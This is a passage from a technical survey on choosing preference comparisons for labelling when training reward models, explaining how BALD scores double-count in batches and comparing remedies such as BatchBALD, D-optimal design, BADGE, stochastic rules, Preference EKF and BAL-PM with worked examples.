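The two-member ensemble from the first section shows the same effect with no approximation at all. One member predicts 0.9 for a comparison, the other predicts 0.1, and they start out equally plausible. The first label is worth 0.368 nats and leaves one member with a probability of 0.9. On a second copy, the average prediction for the response that has just won is then

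$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

which has an entropy of 0.471 nats. Subtracting the members' average entropy of 0.325 leaves 0.146. A second copy is therefore worth about 0.15 nats, although its separate score is still 0.37. A third copy adds 0.08.

Ten copies have a combined score of 3.68 nats, but the uncertainty about which of two equally plausible members is right is only $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, so most of that sum can't be real information. Larger ensembles have a similar limit. With 20 equally plausible members it is $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats, while a batch of 320 comparisons that score 0.1 each would have a total score of 32.

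Noisier labels overlap less in the information they provide. If the members predict 0.72 and 0.28, which corresponds to the 60% agreement at the bottom of the range for human labellers, the first label provides only 0.100 nats, but a second copy still adds 0.081.

| Two members' predictions | First label | Second copy | Ten copies, summed scores | Ten copies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.146 | 3.68 | 0.69 |
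| 0.72 and 0.28 | 0.100 | 0.081 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

When individual labels are unreliable, repeating a comparison helps average out the noise. Two near-copies in a batch of human preferences may therefore waste very little, but ten waste about half their apparent value, and the waste grows with the number of copies.

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, proved that for any Bayesian classifier, the sum of the individual BALD scores is an upper limit on the information in the batch. The BALD score of a batch, like that of a single comparison, is an entropy of predictions minus an average entropy given a particular model. The labels are independent given the model, so the subtracted term is the same whether the rule scores the comparisons together or separately. The first term can be larger when they are scored separately, because the entropy of several labels together is never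 more than the sum of their separate entropies. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) identifies the amount by which the sum exceeds the batch score as the total correlation of the predicted labels, a standard measure of how far a set of variables is from independence.

### Double counting in image classifiers

The cleanest experiments come from image classification, where researchers can deliberately add copies to a pool. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal took MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and included every training image three times with slight random noise added to each version. When they used the BALD score to choose ten images at a time, the classifier learned more slowly than one trained on randomly chosen images, and the results got worse as they added more copies.

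The problem also occurred on ordinary MNIST, which has no deliberately added copies. Raising the batch size from 1 to 40, with the same score and pool, substantially reduced performance. The scores worked well for choosing one image at a time, so the loss came from using them to choose a batch. On EMNIST, which adds letters and has 47 classes, BALD did no better than random selection even with batches of five, and it chose too few examples from some classes.

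In *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly the ranking goes out of date. They trained a digit classifier on 20 images, recorded the BALD scores, and then added labels one at a time, rescoring after each. The old and new rankings stayed fairly similar across all images, but among the 1% that had scored highest at the start, the correlation vanished quickly and became negative after about 50 labels. The most informative images had become some of the least informative. The team attributes this to the classifier having learned from similar images. A batch taken from the top of the original list would therefore come from the part of the ranking that changes most.

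These classifiers were small and used dropout to estimate uncertainty, so the numbers don't transfer to language reward models. But the mechanism depends only on correlated predictions, which reward models also have. Melo and colleagues reported the problem in language reward models, with some prompts appearing more than ten times in the first batch BALD chose.

### Why near-copies reach the top together

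Double counting matters mainly when the highest scores are clustered in the pool, and several properties of reward models and preference data tend to cluster them.

Scores change gradually over feature space. The standard deviation of a reward gap, $\sqrt{d^\top S d}$, behaves like a length, so a small change in $d$ can change it only slightly. Suppose a comparison has a standard deviation of 2, and its feature difference differs from a neighbour's by a vector with a standard deviation of 0.2. The neighbour's standard deviation must then lie between 1.8 and 2.2. If it is also 2, the correlation between the two gaps is 0.995, and labelling the first comparison reduces the neighbour's uncertainty almost as much as it would reduce a copy's. High-scoring comparisons therefore cluster in feature space. If the reward model was trained on no legal questions and the pool contains 400 about tenancy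 law, all 400 may score highly, and a batch of 320 could consist entirely of them.

Preference pools also contain many comparisons on the same prompt. Melo and colleagues' pool has between six and seven comparisons for each of its roughly 14,000 prompts. A random batch of 320 would still contain few repeats. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the prompts, it would include about three pairs that share a prompt. The repetition in BALD's batches therefore comes mainly from the scores. (The shared prompt offset isn't responsible, since it cancels when the rule scores choice probabilities.)

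The highest-scoring comparisons overlap partly because the reward gap between responses A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Nine responses to one prompt therefore give 36 comparisons but only eight independent gaps. A single unusual response makes the overlap much worse. Suppose all nine rewards vary independently across the posterior, with a variance of 4 for the unusual response and 0.5 for each of the others. The gaps in the eight comparisons that include the unusual response each have a variance of 4.5 and a correlation of 0.89 with each other. The gaps in the other 28 comparisons have a variance of 1. With predictions near 0.5, the top eight scores add up to 3.02 nats, but the eight labels together provide only 1.52 nats because they all mostly measure how good the unusual response is.

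The ensemble's design can also concentrate disagreement. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), as in many recent systems, every head reads the same feature vector from one frozen language model. The heads also train on the same labels, which constrain them in the same directions of feature space and leave the others free. The heads can differ only in the free directions, so comparisons that point along them all score highly. Using few heads narrows the range further, because the weights of $K$ linear heads can vary in at most $K-1$ directions around their average. An ensemble of 20 heads can therefore represent at most 19 independent sources of uncertainty across the whole pool.

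Because of this sharing, two comparisons can give the heads nearly the same input even if they look different to a reader. A question about a tenant's deposit and one about a patent might have nearly the same feature difference if the language model's features mainly encode that both responses discuss the law. A less noticeable error occurs when the features merge two kinds of question that people judge by different standards. The calculated correlation is then close to 1, and the second kind appears redundant even though its labels would have added new information. All overlap figures in this section measure overlap in the reward model's own features.

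A longer feature difference also raises a comparison's score, because doubling the difference quadruples its variance. Before any labels are collected, if prior variance is equal in every direction, ranking by variance is the same as ranking by length. Garbled text, an unfamiliar language or a response far longer than the one it is compared with can all produce unusually large feature differences, and examples of the same type often lie close together in feature space. Favoring long differences makes sense if the reward really is linear in the features, since they provide more information about the weights, just as a slope is easier to measure over a longer distance. If the reward isn't linear, the rule uses labels on comparisons at the edge of feature space, and the model learns weights that may not suit the ordinary comparisons in the middle.

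The remaining cause is that rules based on total uncertainty, such as choosing the predictions nearest 0.5, tend to return to the noisiest regions. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues tested this on images of characters, some hidden behind random shapes. Selection by entropy favored the hidden characters, which no classifier could have identified, so the model learned less. In preference data, the equivalent is a group of near-identical summaries of one post. Predictions for comparisons between them stay near 0.5 however many labels are collected, so the rule can keep choosing them indefinitely. When Melo and colleagues replaced epistemic uncertainty with total uncertainty in their selection method, it performed much worse.

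Label noise can also produce clusters even when a rule accounts for overlap. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives a simple two-class example in which scoring a pair of points together still selects two similar points in a noisy region. It attributes this to the noise, which makes the penalty for similarity too small to matter. The two-member table suggests that some of this behaviour is reasonable, since a second noisy label on the same comparison has most of the first label's value. It becomes a problem if the rule counts disagreement between people as uncertainty that more labels could remove.

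### When separate scores do little harm

Scoring each comparison separately is safe when people label one comparison at a time and the reward model updates correctly after each label. In the earlier pool of twenty, labelling one copy lowers the variance of the other nine from 4 to 2 and their scores from 0.347 to 0.203 nats. The unrelated comparisons still score 0.280, so the rule selects from them next without a measure of similarity. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal show that this one-at-a-time procedure is the ideal that batch methods approximate, provided that training uses all the information in each label.

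Removing the overlap doesn't guarantee a gain over random selection. Zhou and Biyik selected one comparison at a time on simulated robot-control tasks, updated after every label, and measured how quickly the reward model's predictions improved on held-out comparisons. Active selection clearly beat random selection when they estimated uncertainty with an ensemble, and by a smaller margin with a Laplace approximation. With their own Kalman filter, which was the best or joint best method overall, the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.077$). With dropout, active selection was slightly worse than random. Batch overlap can't explain the last two results, so poor scores or a pool of comparisons that are about equally useful must also be able to cancel the benefit of active selection.

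The overlap in a batch depends on both the number of copies and how informative each label is. For $b$ copies, the summed score is $\tfrac{b}{2}\ln(1+wv)$ and the true value is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+bwv)$. The two are close when $bwv$ is well below 1. Late in training, when the variance has fallen to 0.1 and $wv$ is 0.025, ten copies have a summed score of 0.123 nats and a true value of 0.112, so overlap removes only about a tenth of the summed score. For a thousand copies at the same variance, the summed score is 12.3 nats and the true value is 1.6. A tighter posterior therefore allows bigger batches, but the thousands of comparisons in a commercial order could still overlap heavily.

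Experiments with frozen scores fit this account. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues stopped updating the BALD scores at two points in training and kept selecting images by the old ones. Scores frozen at 20 labels worked for roughly the next 20 and then led to clearly worse accuracy, while scores frozen at 120 labels did as well as fresh ones for the next 50. *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023) similarly conjectures that separate scoring becomes a good approximation as the total correlation shrinks, but not early in learning. This is a problem for active selection because a good rule should improve the early labels most.

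Pools without near-copies are also safe, because the sum is exact when the gaps are uncorrelated. Removing duplicate text is not enough to create such a pool. The problem still occurred on ordinary MNIST, which has no planted duplicates, because different images of a digit can resolve the same uncertainty. A pool with one comparison per prompt would avoid the overlap between responses to the same prompt, but it would still contain 400 different tenancy questions.

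Random thinning, such as Gleave and Irving's draws of 16 comparisons, limits how far a batch can concentrate. A region that makes up 1% of the pool appears in only about 15% of such draws, so it can fill at most about 15% of the batch on average, even if all its comparisons outrank everything else. Taking the top scores from the whole pool has no such limit. Thinning therefore weakens redundancy as an explanation for Gleave and Irving's negative result, but doesn't rule it out, because their rule could still choose a region about 15 times as often as random selection would. Noise in the scores also spreads out the selections. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal left the noise from dropout in their BALD scores because it usually improved the results.

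### Returning to one region after every update

One-at-a-time labelling prevents repetition only if the posterior reasonably describes how people choose. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, warned that information-based scores all assume the set of possible models is correct, which "may prove to be their main weakness". A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Correct updating doesn't fix misspecification, because Bayes' rule only moves probability among parameter settings that are all wrong.

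A wrong assumption about label noise is enough to make a selection rule keep choosing copies of the same comparison. Suppose people are evenly split on the earlier comparison, where the two members predict 0.9 and 0.1. The first label raises one member's probability to 0.9 and lowers the score of the next copy to 0.146 nats. Half the time, the second label contradicts the first, which makes the members equally plausible again and returns the score to 0.368 nats. After ten labels, the chance of an exact tie is 25%, and the expected score of an eleventh copy is about 0.10 nats. If one of the members had been right, these figures would be 0.15% and less than 0.001 nats. The rule may select other comparisons for a while, but contradictory labels keep raising this one's score again.

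A wrong assumption about the shape of the reward can have the same effect without any contradictory labels. Suppose a linear head has one feature, the amount of detail in a response, with a prior variance of 1. If the feature difference is 1 in one group of comparisons and 4 in another, their variances are 1 and 16. When predictions are near 0.5, one label from the second group lowers the variances to 0.2 and 3.2, and ten labels lower them to 0.024 and 0.39. Each label reduces both variances by the same proportion, so the second group remains 16 times as uncertain. The rule keeps choosing from it until the group runs out or the predictions there become very confident.

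If the reward were linear, this would be the right choice, because the slope measured over large differences would also apply to small ones. But suppose people value extra detail up to a point and dislike it beyond that. Comparisons between very brief and very long responses may then give a slope near zero, even though the first few added details matter a great deal and most ordinary comparisons involve differences of that size. The posterior concentrates on the wrong slope, and the labels that would reveal the error come from the first group, which the rule always ranks last.

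*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) describes the general problem. Active learning uses the model both to choose the data and to learn from them, so an error in the model can distort both steps. The error does more damage when the chosen data don't represent the cases on which people will use the model, and the BALD score ignores how representative the data are. The paper's upper bound on prediction error under misspecification is proportional to the largest ratio of an input type's share of use to its share of the training data. If a type of prompt makes up 10% of use but only 1% of the labels, the largest ratio is at least 10. The result is for numerical predictions with squared error, so it applies to preference models only by analogy.

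*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) gives a sequential example. An algorithm searched for two hidden objects on a plane by choosing where to measure signal strength, updating its posterior after every measurement. With a correct model, the measurements gathered around both objects. When the experimenters corrupted some readings in a way the model did not allow for, the algorithm misidentified which areas still needed exploring and failed to find both objects. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns more generally that information gain can favour measurements that look highly informative under the assumed model but provide much less information in practice.

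## Taking earlier picks into account when filling a batch

Several methods fill a batch one comparison at a time, using the predictable overlap between labels to give each candidate less credit for information the earlier picks would already provide. Others approximate this effect with distances or random noise, which takes less computation. All of these methods rely on the reward model's uncertainty, so they can't correct the misspecified models described above.

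### BatchBALD

Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal replaced the sum of separate scores with one BALD score for the whole batch, called BatchBALD. For $b$ comparisons and $K$ ensemble members, it is

$$H(y_1, \dots, y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_{k,i})$$

where $y_i$ is the unknown label of comparison $i$ and $p_{k,i}$ is member $k$'s prediction for it. The first term is the entropy of all the labels together. To compute it, the rule takes each possible combination of labels and averages the probability that the members give it.

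If a batch contains two copies of the comparison on which one member predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, both labels favour the first response with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41$, and both favour the second with the same probability. Each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.09. The joint entropy is 1.165 nats, and subtracting 0.325 for each label leaves 0.514, the sum of the 0.368 and 0.146 found earlier for the first and second labels.

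A pool of 92,858 comparisons contains more than $10^{900}$ different batches of 320, so it is impossible to try them all. BatchBALD instead fills the batch greedily. It starts with the comparison with the highest BALD score, then repeatedly adds whichever comparison raises the batch score most. The increase is the information the new label would add beyond the labels already planned, averaged over the answers people might give.

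Greedy filling has a guarantee because the batch score is submodular, meaning that a comparison adds less to a larger batch than to a smaller one it contains. Suppose the best possible batch of $b$ comparisons provides $F$ nats and the greedy batch has reached $G$ so far. Adding the whole of the best batch would close the gap $F - G$. By submodularity, at least one of its $b$ comparisons would close $1/b$ of the gap on its own, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After $b$ picks, the remaining gap is at most

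$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{b}\right)^{b} F < \frac{F}{e}$$

so the greedy batch provides at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the information in the best batch. For three picks the floor is 70%.

The proof assumes that the labels are independent once the reward model's parameters are known. This can fail when one person labels several comparisons. If that person likes long answers more than the reward model accounts for, a second label can help separate their taste from the quality of the responses, so two labels together may provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone. The guarantee also assumes exact scores. It covers only information about the parameters, which may not improve accuracy on the prompts that matter.

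### What joint scoring costs and saves

The number of label combinations doubles with each comparison added to the batch, so 13 comparisons have 8,192 combinations and 320 have about $10^{96}$. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal switch to a random sample of 10,000 combinations when going through them all would take longer. They switched after about four images when there were ten image classes, but the same limit would allow about 13 comparisons because each has only two possible labels.

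Sampling makes the computation feasible but still slow. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues found that BatchBALD took 566 seconds to choose 10 images from a pool of 10,000 with ten classes, and more than eight hours to choose 500. If the time scales with the size of the pool, the batch and the set of possible labels, choosing 320 comparisons from a pool of 92,858 would take about ten hours on the same hardware. That would be acceptable for a weekly order from a vendor, but not for experiments that choose many batches. Melo and colleagues considered even greedy approximations impractical for language reward models. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* proposes Large BatchBALD, an approximation to the joint score that takes less computation, and tests it on images and text.

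The experiment with duplicated digits shows how many labels joint scoring can save. The classifier started with 20 labelled images and chose ten more at a time, using ten dropout masks as its ensemble. The table gives the number of labels it needed to reach 90% accuracy.

| Extra copies of each image | Separate BALD scores | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
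| 4 | 300 | 100 |

Adding copies made no difference to BatchBALD, while scoring images separately took three times as many labels. BatchBALD had to use the same dropout masks for all images. With fresh masks for each image, predictions for two copies would vary independently, and the copies would look unrelated.

Savings were smaller without artificial copies. On ordinary MNIST with 100 masks, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while separate scoring needed 250. The test most similar to reward modelling used CINIC-10, a larger image dataset, and a network already trained on other images. BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy after 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 needed with separate scoring. A pool of preference data with many comparisons per prompt probably falls between these cases.

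### Choosing by determinant with a linear head

A linear head makes joint scoring much cheaper. Under the Gaussian approximation, the information from a batch is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\!\left(H + \sum_{i} w_i\, d_i d_i^\top\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det H$$

where $H$ contains the prior and the earlier labels. This equals the log-determinant used above to compare ten copies with ten unrelated comparisons, written with one row per feature instead of one per comparison. Statisticians call the choice that maximises it D-optimal design. The determinant measures how tightly the labels confine the weights in all directions at once, so repeated labels in one direction soon add little.

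The greedy version scores each candidate by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 + w\,d^\top S d)$, adds the highest-scoring one to the batch and updates the covariance $S$ with the Sherman-Morrison formula, which doesn't require the label. The example below has five comparisons, three features and a prior variance of 1 in each direction. Every prediction is 0.5, so $w = 0.25$. The last three columns give the variance of each reward gap before each pick.

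| Comparison | Feature difference | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | **4.00** | – | – |
| 2 | (1.9, 0.4, 0) | 3.77 | 1.97 | 1.61 |
| 3 | (1.9, 0, 0.4) | 3.77 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| 4 | (1, 1.5, 0) | 3.25 | **2.75** | – |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1.5) | 2.25 | 2.25 | **2.25** |

Separate scoring would choose comparisons 1, 2 and 3, which all mainly measure the first feature. The greedy rule also starts with comparison 1. That pick halves the variance of the first weight, from 1 to 0.5, and nearly halves the variances of comparisons 2 and 3. Comparison 4 loses only 0.5 because most of its variance comes from the second feature, so it goes next. For the third pick, the updated covariance is

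$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.463 & -0.111 & 0 \\ -0.111 & 0.667 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and comparison 5, which had the lowest score at the start, now has the highest. The three picks add 0.347, 0.262 and 0.223 nats, for a total of 0.83. Comparisons 1, 2 and 3 have separate scores that sum to 1.01 nats but together provide only 0.70. In this small pool, the greedy batch is also the best of the ten possible batches of three.

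After each pick, the rule needs one matrix-vector product and one dot product per candidate. With 512 features and a pool of 92,858, a batch of 320 takes about 15 billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in seconds. Computation time is therefore no reason to score comparisons separately when the model has a linear head.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to the last layer of reward models for language. They point out that the formula balances exploring more of the feature space, which favors long feature differences, with choosing comparisons whose outcomes are uncertain, because a label adds little if its outcome is almost certain. At a predicted probability of 0.95, $w$ is 0.0475, so a comparison needs more than five times the variance to score as highly as one at 0.5. One version of their rule includes the information from earlier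 labels, and the other considers only the new batch. Two methods from classical experimental design performed best in their benchmark of eight rules, which covered two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

However, their implementation again scores each comparison separately instead of picking greedily. It supposes that people label the entire pool, estimates how much the determinant would fall without each comparison, and keeps those with the largest effect. This amounts to ranking comparisons by $w\,d^\top M^{-1} d$, where $M$ is the information matrix for the whole pool. The score penalises a comparison for having copies in the pool, whether or not they are in the batch. Suppose the pool contains 400 copies of one comparison and ten copies of another, all with a prior $wv$ of 1 and with no overlap between the two groups. If $M$ includes the prior, each of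 the 400 scores $1/401$, or 0.0025, and each of the ten scores $1/11$, or 0.091. The shortcut therefore stops the large group from dominating, but it fills a batch of ten with the ten copies from the smaller group.

### Spreading out gradients with BADGE

BADGE (Batch Active learning by Diverse Gradient Embeddings) needs neither an ensemble nor a posterior. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, represent each unlabelled example by the change its label would make to the model's last layer. The label is unknown, so they use the one the model considers most likely. For a linear reward head, this gives the vector

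$$g = -(1 - \hat p)\,\hat d$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability of the predicted winner and $\hat d$ is the winner's features minus the loser's. At a prediction of 0.5 the vector is half as long as the feature difference, and at 0.9 it is a tenth as long. Ash and colleagues prove that any other label would produce a gradient at least as long, so the length is a cautious estimate of the comparison's effect.

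BADGE then fills the batch with k-means++ seeding, a method for choosing starting points for clustering. It draws the first comparison at random. It draws each later one with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. A copy with an identical gradient has a distance of zero, so BADGE can't choose it. Confident predictions have short gradients that lie close together, so the batch rarely includes many of them. Ash and colleagues also tried sampling batches in proportion to a determinant of their gradients, which is closer to D-optimal design. Accuracy was almost identical, but k-means++ was much faster.

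The distance measure has a weakness on preference data. Suppose the model predicts 0.51 for one comparison and 0.49 for a near-copy. The predicted winners differ, so the gradients point in opposite directions, the near-copies look far apart, and the batch may include both. A determinant would not have this problem, because reversing a vector does not change the determinant's value.

BADGE's measure of uncertainty also includes label noise, so gradients stay large on comparisons where people are evenly split. It measures distances only within the new batch, so it can return to the same region in every batch.

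Experiments support taking earlier picks into account when batches are large. Ash and colleagues tested seven selection rules in 33 settings, which combined seven datasets, three types of network and batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. BADGE performed best overall. A rule that chose the examples with the smallest gap in predicted probability between the top two classes did as well with batches of 100 or 1,000, but fell behind at 10,000, where redundancy should matter most. Choosing for diversity alone often did worse than random selection on complex images when the network wasn't suited to images, because distances between its features meant little.

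### Adding randomness to the scores

The cheapest remedy is to draw the batch at random, giving comparisons with higher scores a better chance. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues treat today's scores as a noisy guide to what the scores will be after a few more labels. They propose three rules for a comparison with BALD score $s$ and rank $r$, where the highest score has rank 1:

| Rule | Probability of selection proportional to |
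|---|---|
| PowerBALD | $s^{\beta}$ |
| SoftmaxBALD | $e^{\beta s}$ |
| SoftRankBALD | $r^{-\beta}$ |

When the parameter $\beta$ is zero, all three rules select at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to picking the highest-scoring examples. A whole batch can be drawn without replacement by adding independent Gumbel noise to $\log s$, $s$ or $-\log r$ and taking the examples with the highest totals. This takes about as long as ordinary ranking. In the timing test, choosing 500 images took 0.2 seconds, compared with 409 seconds for BADGE.

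The three rules can produce very different batches from the same pool. Suppose the 400 tenancy questions each score 0.10 nats and the other 92,458 comparisons each score 0.01. The table gives the expected number of tenancy questions in a batch of 320, with $\beta = 1$ for the stochastic rules.

| Rule | Tenancy questions in the batch |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | 320 |
| SoftRankBALD | about 110 |
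| PowerBALD | about 13 |
| SoftmaxBALD | 1 or 2 |
| Random selection | 1 or 2 |

SoftmaxBALD is almost random here because a yes-or-no label provides at most $\ln 2$ nats. With $\beta = 1$, an example with the highest possible score is therefore only twice as likely to be selected as one with a score of zero. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues found PowerBALD and SoftmaxBALD fairly insensitive to $\beta$ on images and recommend a default of 1. They also report good results with a tuned value of 8, but PowerBALD with that value would fill the batch above entirely with tenancy questions. Real scores vary more gradually than in this example, but $\beta$ still needs checking on preference data.

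None of the three rules measures overlap. PowerBALD would choose about 13 tenancy questions whether the 400 were copies of one question or covered 400 separate points of law. Thirteen is probably more than enough if the questions are copies, but if they cover separate points, the batch would miss much of what the reward model needs to learn.

Even so, the rules did well on images. On MNIST repeated four times, all three clearly beat choosing the examples with the highest BALD scores, and PowerBALD and SoftRankBALD almost matched BatchBALD. On a set of 500,000 traffic-camera images, which contains natural duplicates, PowerBALD performed about as well as BADGE, and both slightly outperformed BALD. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to keep choosing the highest-scoring examples. Melo and colleagues tested all three rules on preference data, where their own method,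 which spreads the batch across prompts, did better.

### Two limits of small ensembles

BatchBALD measures overlap only as accurately as its ensemble represents uncertainty. Small ensembles have two limits that matter much more when choosing a batch than when choosing a single comparison.

The $\ln K$ limit on total information, mentioned earlier, holds because the labels can at most identify the correct member:

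$$I(\text{labels};\, \text{member}) = H(\text{member}) - H(\text{member} \mid \text{labels}) \le \ln K$$

With ten members, the limit is 2.3 nats. If a batch has 320 comparisons that score 0.05 nats each, their separate scores add up to 16 nats, but at most 46 of them could add their full 0.05 before the batch score reached the limit. Near the limit, every remaining candidate appears to add almost nothing, so rounding and sampling errors decide the rest of the batch. Raising the limit to 16 nats would require about 8.9 million members. A developer can check for this problem by comparing the batch score with $\ln K$ as the batch fills.

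A small ensemble can also make unrelated comparisons look like copies. The overlap between two comparisons depends on the correlation between the members' deviations from their average prediction on each one. For each comparison, these deviations sum to zero, so with $K$ members they can vary in only $K - 1$ directions. With two members, there is only one direction, so any two comparisons on which the members disagree have a correlation of 1 or −1.

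Larger ensembles still produce correlations by chance. If the deviations on two unrelated comparisons are independent and normally distributed, their measured correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{K-1}$. The last column of the table shows how many unrelated comparisons in a pool of 92,858 would have a correlation stronger than 0.9 with a given pick.

| Members | Maximum information | Directions | Typical chance correlation | Apparent near-copies |
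|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 nats | 4 | 0.50 | about 3,500 |
| 10 | 2.3 nats | 9 | 0.33 | about 36 |
| 20 | 3.0 nats | 19 | 0.23 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 nats | 99 | 0.10 | fewer than 1 |

An ensemble of 20 members is enough to avoid most cases where comparisons look like near-copies by chance, but weaker chance correlations add up over hundreds of picks. After 19 picks in different directions, the ensemble has no new direction left, so every other comparison looks like a mixture of those already chosen. Adding more heads to a frozen language model relaxes both limits and takes little compute. The Gaussian posterior of a linear head avoids both limits because it can represent as many directions as there are features and its information has no fixed maximum.

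### Updating after each label

A project might not need large batches if its reward model could update within seconds. Zhou and Biyik designed Preference EKF for such fast updates. It uses an extended Kalman filter to maintain a Gaussian posterior over a neural network's parameters, and updates that posterior after each label without reprocessing earlier ones.

A full covariance matrix would be too large for most networks, so the filter works in a subspace. Zhou and Biyik first train the network on eight labelled comparisons for 420 steps. They discard the first 20 versions of the parameters, keep every second one after that, and use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the 200 remaining versions vary. The network's parameters are then

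$$\theta = A z + \theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the final version from the warm-up, the columns of $A$ are the 200 directions, and $z$ contains 200 coordinates. The filter learns only $z$, so its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has 40,000 entries regardless of the size of the network.

For a new comparison, let $p$ be the predicted probability that the first response wins and $h$ the gradient of $p$ with respect to $z$. If $y$ is 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise, the update for the mean $\mu$ and covariance is

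$$k = \frac{\Sigma h}{h^\top \Sigma h + V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + k\,(y - p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - k\,h^\top \Sigma$$

where $V$ is the assumed variance of the label noise. A surprising label moves the mean further. Before each update, the filter also adds a little variance in every direction so that it doesn't become too confident to learn.

Zhou and Biyik set $V$ to 0.07, although a label with a predicted probability of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25. Near 0.5, each label can therefore reduce the variance up to about 3.6 times as much as it should under the Bradley-Terry model. This may do little harm with their simulated labels, of which about 5% to 15% were wrong, but human preference labels are noisier. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings.

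The main tests covered 12 simulated control tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded robot behaviour. The tasks included running, hopping, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and navigating mazes. Each had a pool of 150,000 comparisons between short recordings and a budget of 60 labels after the warm-up. Preference EKF predicted held-out preferences significantly better than an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation, and about as well as a sampling method applied to the last layer. With active selection, a Preference EKF run took 12 minutes, compared with almost six hours for the Laplace approximation and 13 hours for the sampling method.

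The evidence that its active selection saves labels is weaker. Its advantage over random selection was not statistically significant on these tasks. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted preferences well, and active selection didn't beat random selection for any of them. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had different preferences, which a single Gaussian can't represent. In the simulated tasks, all methods produced robot policies of similar quality, even those with better reward models.

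The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a language model. At 12 seconds per label, the 64,832 comparisons of the Reddit project would need about nine days of computing instead of the 450 estimated earlier, but labellers would still have to work one at a time.

The filter could also help fill batches, because the label $y$ appears only in the update for the mean. A rule could update the covariance when it sends out a comparison, choose the next one immediately, and correct the mean when the label arrives. This would be a greedy log-determinant rule for a neural network, with $p$ and $h$ slightly out of date until the labels came back. Zhou and Biyik chose one comparison at a time in their experiments, so their results don't show how well this would work.

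The table compares the methods. None of them considers which prompts the reward model will face in use or protects against poor worst-case coverage.

| Method | Main cost | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchBALD | Hours for a batch of hundreds | Overlap between labels, as measured by the ensemble | The $\ln K$ limit and chance correlations |
| Greedy log-determinant | One dot product per candidate for each pick | Overlap within the batch and with earlier labels | Distinctions absent from the features, and non-linear rewards |
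| Shen and colleagues' shortcut | One matrix for the pool and one ranking | Dominance by large groups of copies | Small groups of copies |
| BADGE | One distance per candidate for each pick | Similar gradients within the batch | Label noise, overlap with earlier batches, and near-copies with opposite predictions |
| PowerBALD, SoftmaxBALD and SoftRankBALD | About the same as ranking | Concentration on the highest scores | Overlap itself, and the choice of $\beta$ |
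| Preference EKF, one label at a time | A fast update, but labellers must take turns | Overlap with all earlier labels | Uncertainty outside the subspace, and differences between labellers |

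## Spreading queries across prompts with an entropy term

Early attempts to use Bayesian active learning for language reward models had disappointing results, which Melo and colleagues traced to redundant batches. Their selection rule, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), still scores each comparison separately with BALD, which takes little compute, but adds an entropy term that favours prompts unlike those already selected. This term depends only on the prompts, so BAL-PM doesn't need to calculate how much the labels of two comparisons overlap.

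### How BAL-PM scores a comparison

For a comparison between responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, the score is

$$\text{BALD}(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\left(\log D(x) - \frac{\psi(n(x)+1)}{d}\right)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, labelled or not. The distance is measured in the feature space of the frozen language model.
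- $n(x)$ is the number of selected prompts that lie closer to $x$ than that neighbour. It counts prompts from earlier batches and from the batch in progress.
- $\psi$ is the digamma function. For a whole number $n$, $\psi(n+1)$ equals $-0.577 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$.
- $d$ is the number of dimensions of the feature space, although in practice it is a setting that developers can tune.
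- $\beta$ controls how much the spread of the prompts counts relative to the reward model's uncertainty.

The expression in brackets estimates how much $x$ would add to the entropy of the selected prompts. Entropy measures how widely points spread in a feature space. It is the average negative log density at the points, so adding a point in an empty area raises it and adding one in a crowded area lowers it.

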